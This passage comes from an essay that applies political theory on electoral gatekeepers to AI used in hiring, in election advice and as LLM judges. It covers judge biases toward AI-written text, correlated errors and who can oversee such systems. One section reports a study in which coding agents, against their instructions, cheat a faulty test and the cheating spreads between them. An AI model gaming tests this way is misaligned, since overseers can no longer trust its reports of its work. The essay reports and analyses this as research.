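In this example, even a gatekeeper who is right 80% of the time makes the outcome slightly worse, because the test already stops most unsuited people and the gatekeeper mainly adds mistakes by rejecting suited ones. If the test were much weaker, passing 80% of the unsuited, and cost 90% of what the job is worth, the same gatekeeper would raise the share of correct decisions from 77.5% to 83%. Koren proves that a sufficiently accurate gatekeeper always helps and that a poor one can do harm. When most of the people who would pass the test are unsuited, a gatekeeper who is right only slightly more than half the time can help by rejecting many of them.

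In politics, the general election is the later test, so the value of a party filter depends on how well voters would judge without it, the question that divided Hume, Madison and Smith. The model also assumes that candidates pay most of their costs after the gatekeeper approves them. That roughly fits a party that pays for its nominees' campaigns, but it fits Sierra Leone less well, because people there paid their parties while still competing for the nomination. A gatekeeper who charges in advance should discourage doubtful candidates, but will also discourage able ones who are poor.

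If Ceaser is right, the framers hoped to change the pool of candidates in a different way, by getting ambitious men to build records of public service instead of popular followings. Koren's candidates cannot improve in this way, because their suitability is fixed before they apply. Intermediaries who reward good service might improve the candidates even if they were no better than voters at telling which ones are abler. By the same reasoning, intermediaries who reward loyalty would teach ambitious people to be loyal.

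Gatekeepers may also know some candidates better than others. In a version of the model with two competing candidates, the one the gatekeeper judges less accurately is more reluctant to apply. If the gatekeeper learns from past applicants, this reluctance widens the gap in accuracy. Koren suggests that favoring the less familiar candidate in close cases can offset the problem. A Swedish party leader who has watched one member for seven years will know far less about someone who joined last month. An able newcomer may reasonably decide not to apply, and studies that compare only the people who ran will omit that person.

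## Giving AI systems the gatekeeper's role

George Mason doubted that voters in a country as large as the United States could know enough about presidential candidates to compare them. AI reduces that difficulty because it can interview or read about thousands of people at little cost. Most systems now doing this are large language models, programs like ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text and can hold a conversation or grade an essay. Employers use them to sort applicants, some voters ask them about politicians, and AI developers use them to judge other AI systems.

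### Who makes the final decision

The best evidence comes from hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to interviews with human recruiters or AI voice agents. Human recruiters evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. An earlier abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), reports 18% more job starts and 17% higher retention after 30 days. Jabarian and Henkel think the AI's more consistent interviews gave recruiters more useful information. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines. Talking to a stranger shows much less about how someone would govern than about how they would do that job.

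*Better Together* (2025) describes a smaller experiment in which some recruiters saw an AI's report on each candidate's interview and others saw only résumés. Final interviewers, who did not know which recruiters had seen the reports, passed 46% of the candidates shortlisted by the first group and 29% of those shortlisted by the second. The true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. In both experiments the AI informed the people who made the choice, much as pollsters' reports informed party officials in Sierra Leone.

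Software that ranks applicants is closer to a filter. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites surveys in which more than 80% of U.S. employers use AI tools in hiring. In June 2026 a federal judge allowed most of a lawsuit to proceed against Workday, which makes such software. The plaintiffs say the software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its tools do not make hiring decisions. Even if that is formally true, it may matter little, because a recruiter who reads only the 50 highest-ranked applications out of 1,000 has left 950 rejections to the software. Hume had a similar objection to Harrington's senate, which could not pass a law by itself but decided which laws the people could consider.

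Voters who consult a chatbot still make the final decision. About 25% of eligible U.S. voters have asked one about a candidate, according to an estimate in The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*. In an example from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, recommended a sitting mayor over a city council member. Such advice can be based on errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study of four leading chatbots in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving voting tips in the 2026 campaign, but Black Belt News Network reported that they were still giving them six months before the vote.

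A Texas nonprofit has come closest to automating the search for demagogues. BriefGlance's *Texas Group Deploys AI to Find Political 'Builders,' Not 'Dividers'* (2026) describes its Builders Index, which uses AI to rate candidates for voters on whether they build or divide. Such a rating depends on how its makers define "divider," and Smith and Hamilton would have disagreed about who counted as one.

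### Substance and presentation

Hamilton expected electors to see past the "little arts of popularity." Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, tested whether language models can see past an attractive description. They showed a model two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asked which product to choose. They repeated the test with abstracts of scientific papers, and the version that PNAS published in 2025 added film plots.

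In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reconstructed the PNAS results from about 21,800 choices, in which the same five models both wrote and judged the text. On average, the AI judges preferred the AI-written text 78% of the time for products, 63% for films and 61% for papers. When GPT-4 had written the product description, the AI judges chose its version 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges.

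AI systems may sometimes be right to prefer AI writing, because it may be better. In the 2024 experiments, human judges also preferred GPT-4's paper abstracts, choosing them about 60% of the time. But better writing probably doesn't explain the preference for AI-written product descriptions, since most people preferred the human versions. The human judges were a small group of research assistants, and the models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

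Screening résumés is closer to the gatekeeper's problem. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models write their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

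Xu and colleagues attribute this to models favoring their own writing. But a general preference for AI writing could explain much of it, because some of the models they tested showed no consistent preference for their own text over another model's. Żatuchin detected no such preference in the PNAS data, which were probably sufficient to detect one of about 3.4 percentage points or more. An employer could reduce the bias by using several different models if each favored only its own style, but if they all favor AI writing, someone who writes without AI is at a disadvantage with every one of them.

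AI judges also respond to an answer's tone. *JudgeProfile* (2026) measured how well various traits predict the judges' preferences, where 50% would be chance. Assertiveness scored 65%, about the same as depth, while verbosity scored 59% and admitting limitations 58.5%. An assertive answer may also be correct, so these figures do not show that the judges chose badly. Even so, the link between assertiveness and approval should worry anyone using AI judges to screen for demagogues.

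Length affects accuracy less consistently. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four strong LLM judges on six sets of documents. In three sets, their accuracy generally fell as the texts grew longer, but in another it was highest for texts of moderate length.

Models can themselves be more persuasive than competent. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several on the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. The examiners found the models' style and language exceptionally good, but none of the models wrote a consistent, logically sound judgment based on the right law. Newer models may do better. Still, a non-expert reading those judgments would have been in the position of the assembly in Plato's *Gorgias*, listening to a trained speaker who was not a doctor.

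Simple remedies reduce some of these faults. Xu and colleagues reduced the preference for a model's own résumés over human ones by 17% to 63%, either by telling the judge to consider only the content or by combining its vote with those of smaller models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges' standards shift with the pair of answers they are comparing. Having the judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair substantially reduced the problem, and Aristotle preferred standing laws to decrees for much the same reason.

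### Errors in common

The framers kept electors apart so that passion in one meeting would not spread to the others. Language models can make the same mistake without communicating, because they learn from similar text by similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

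Some wrong answers are tempting, so human experts would probably also agree on them more often than chance would predict. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) accounts for this by adjusting for each question's difficulty. After this adjustment, the correlation among leading models hardly changed on one set of questions and fell only slightly on another. The table shows the paper's results for three panels that judged the same 400 pairs of answers.

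| Panel | Average accuracy of each judge | Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five smaller models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three leading models from different companies | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading and five smaller models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The fourth column measures how much independent information the panel's votes contain. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, it equals *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). At a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than two independent ones. By Condorcet's reasoning, three independent judges who are each right 92% of the time should produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. The majority vote of the three leading models was correct 93% of the time, barely better than one of them alone.

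Requiring two gatekeepers to agree on each rejection also protects candidates less when the gatekeepers share errors. Two gatekeepers that each wrongly reject 20% of sound candidates would both reject 4% of them if their errors were independent, but about 13% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

A more varied panel is not always more accurate. The mixed panel in the table had far more independent information than the three leading models but was slightly less accurate, because its weaker members made more mistakes. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel scored higher, 71% to 68%. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge.

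Kim and colleagues also found that a model judging others overrated models less accurate than itself, because it approved wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own would have been incorrect. A mediocre party leader in Sweden might recognize an abler colleague and block him, whereas a mediocre AI judge may fail to recognize the ability.

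### Cheating that spreads

Hume feared large assemblies because a foolish idea could pass from each member to the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports something similar among AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. The agents wrote code for problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code failed. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

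When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% did. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the code of six neighbors. A single planted cheater spread cheating to 30% of agents within a few rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

These agents were in the position of candidates, not electors, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about AI judges. They do show how a gatekeeper's mistakes can affect later applicants, who learn from each approval what works. Even a strict gatekeeper did not fully prevent cheats from spreading. When an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still copied it, even though nearly all the cheats were labeled "rejected."

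Two of the results support precautions the framers would have recognized. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. Replacing an agent also helped, a precaution similar to having electors serve only once. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem. The rate was only 39% when a new agent took over with the first one's notes, close to the 32% for agents whose first problem came with an empty record.

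The choice of model mattered most. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid's tasks were all programming problems. Another study also found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a rival model did.

### A gatekeeper that candidates can study

Candidates could not practice on presidential electors, who met only once, but they can question a public chatbot as often as they like and learn what gets a favorable response. The Jerusalem Post describes a consulting firm's proposal to the campaign of Mike Minogue, a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The firm would publish material written for chatbots, track their answers about the candidates, and keep revising the material until the answers reflected his platform. The campaign did not respond to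 requests for comment. If Ceaser is right that ambitious people adapt to whoever selects them, politicians will learn how to get favorable responses from chatbots, and a test that works this year may fail once politicians know about it.

Many institutions may also use the same model as a gatekeeper. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers filling the same kind of job, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer picked a language model at random, about 20% got none. If all the employers used the same model, 75% would get none, because every employer would interview the same people. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs, but a suitable applicant whom the model wrongly ranked low would also be turned away by all 20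 employers.

A fuller simulation, in which each employer could hire only one person, complicates this result. Applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better when every employer used the same model. The highest-rated applicants chose among several offers, and others took the jobs that these applicants turned down. Employers did best with the latest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their shared errors. But the benefit to applicants depends on having many similar jobs. A country has only one president, so a candidate whom every chatbot underrates has no equivalent office to seek through a different gatekeeper.

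The main advantage of an AI gatekeeper is that people can test it before they trust it. Hossain and colleagues could measure how often their judges erred on the same questions because they had more than a thousand questions with known answers. The framers could not test electors this way. A tester can also give a model the same facts in plain and polished prose and see whether its verdict changes, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends for hiring systems. A human elector who had already read the plain version would probably recognize the same facts in the polished one.

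A high score on one task does not guarantee a high score on another. The three leading judges averaged 92% on one set of questions but only 71% on the set about safety. Few people have ever tried to overthrow a constitution, so there are few known cases on which to test an AI gatekeeper. It could therefore pass thousands of tests on résumés and logic without giving much evidence that it could recognize someone like Louis-Napoleon.

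### Who chooses and dismisses the gatekeeper

Mason wanted the power to impeach presidents partly because candidates might corrupt the electors. An AI gatekeeper also needs someone who can investigate and remove it, but the people it judges usually cannot do either. An employer chooses its screening software and can stop using it, but Claims Journal notes that many applicants do not know when software has screened them. Applicants can sue, but the case against Workday, which began in 2023, was still at an early stage three years later.

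Outside audits give rejected applicants some protection. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely studied what happens when many employers use the same algorithm. Each employer's software could pass its own audit even if every employer rejected the same qualified applicants. To detect this, an audit would have to compare decisions across companies.

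Human review of rejections is another possible check. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies in which applicants thought better of an organization when a manager reviewed an AI's rejection. That is evidence about how fair the process seemed. Review can correct mistakes only if the manager judges independently rather than merely approving the software's decision.

Voters can dismiss a chatbot more easily, by switching to another or ignoring its advice. But its maker can change its answers without asking voters, and a rival chatbot may share its errors. Brazil's experience also suggests that a public authority that bans a gatekeeper may struggle to make the ban work.

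### Madison's branches and AI

Several writers have applied the separation of powers to AI. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) argues that any organized agency, human or artificial, has to direct action, set rules and interpret them. An actor that both directs action and interprets the rules can read them to suit its own plans. For an AI gatekeeper, this is a reason to separate the system that ranks candidates from the one that decides appeals.

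*AgentCity* (2026) turns the idea into a design for large groups of AI agents. The agents choose their work and set budgets and deadlines, but humans set the rules the system uses to evaluate the agents. If the human overseers fail to act on a warning, an automatic mechanism halts the suspect work. This mechanism cannot be frightened into backing down, as the Athenians were when they withdrew their challenge at the trial of the generals, but it can stop only the kinds of misconduct its designers thought to describe.

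*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a "Madisonian architecture" for society. It treats AI as a new center of power alongside people, states and companies, and would spread authority among them so that each checks the others. The American Conservative's *Constitutional Intelligence* argues more simply that a constitution built to restrain people who are not angels can also restrain flawed machines.

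Both arguments have difficulty meeting Madison's requirement that each branch have "a will of its own," as quoted in Teaching American History's *Commentary on Federalist 51*. An AI system depends on a company for its existence, training and funding, so it seems doubtful that it counts as a power separate from that company. Separate AI branches could also run on the same model, or on different models that share most of their errors. Levinson and Pildes argued that party loyalty joins branches that the Constitution divides, and a shared model could likewise join AI branches without any loyalty or plan.

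Madison also relied on ambition to make officials resist one another. A designer who followed him would have to give AI systems rival interests, which could create the danger the checks are meant to control. Those interests may not be necessary. Claude Opus 5.5 had no office to defend, yet it reported Vaid's faulty test every time, so training may supply some of the resistance that Madison expected from rivalry. But the company that trains the gatekeeper would then decide what it resists, and voters would need some way to reject that choice.
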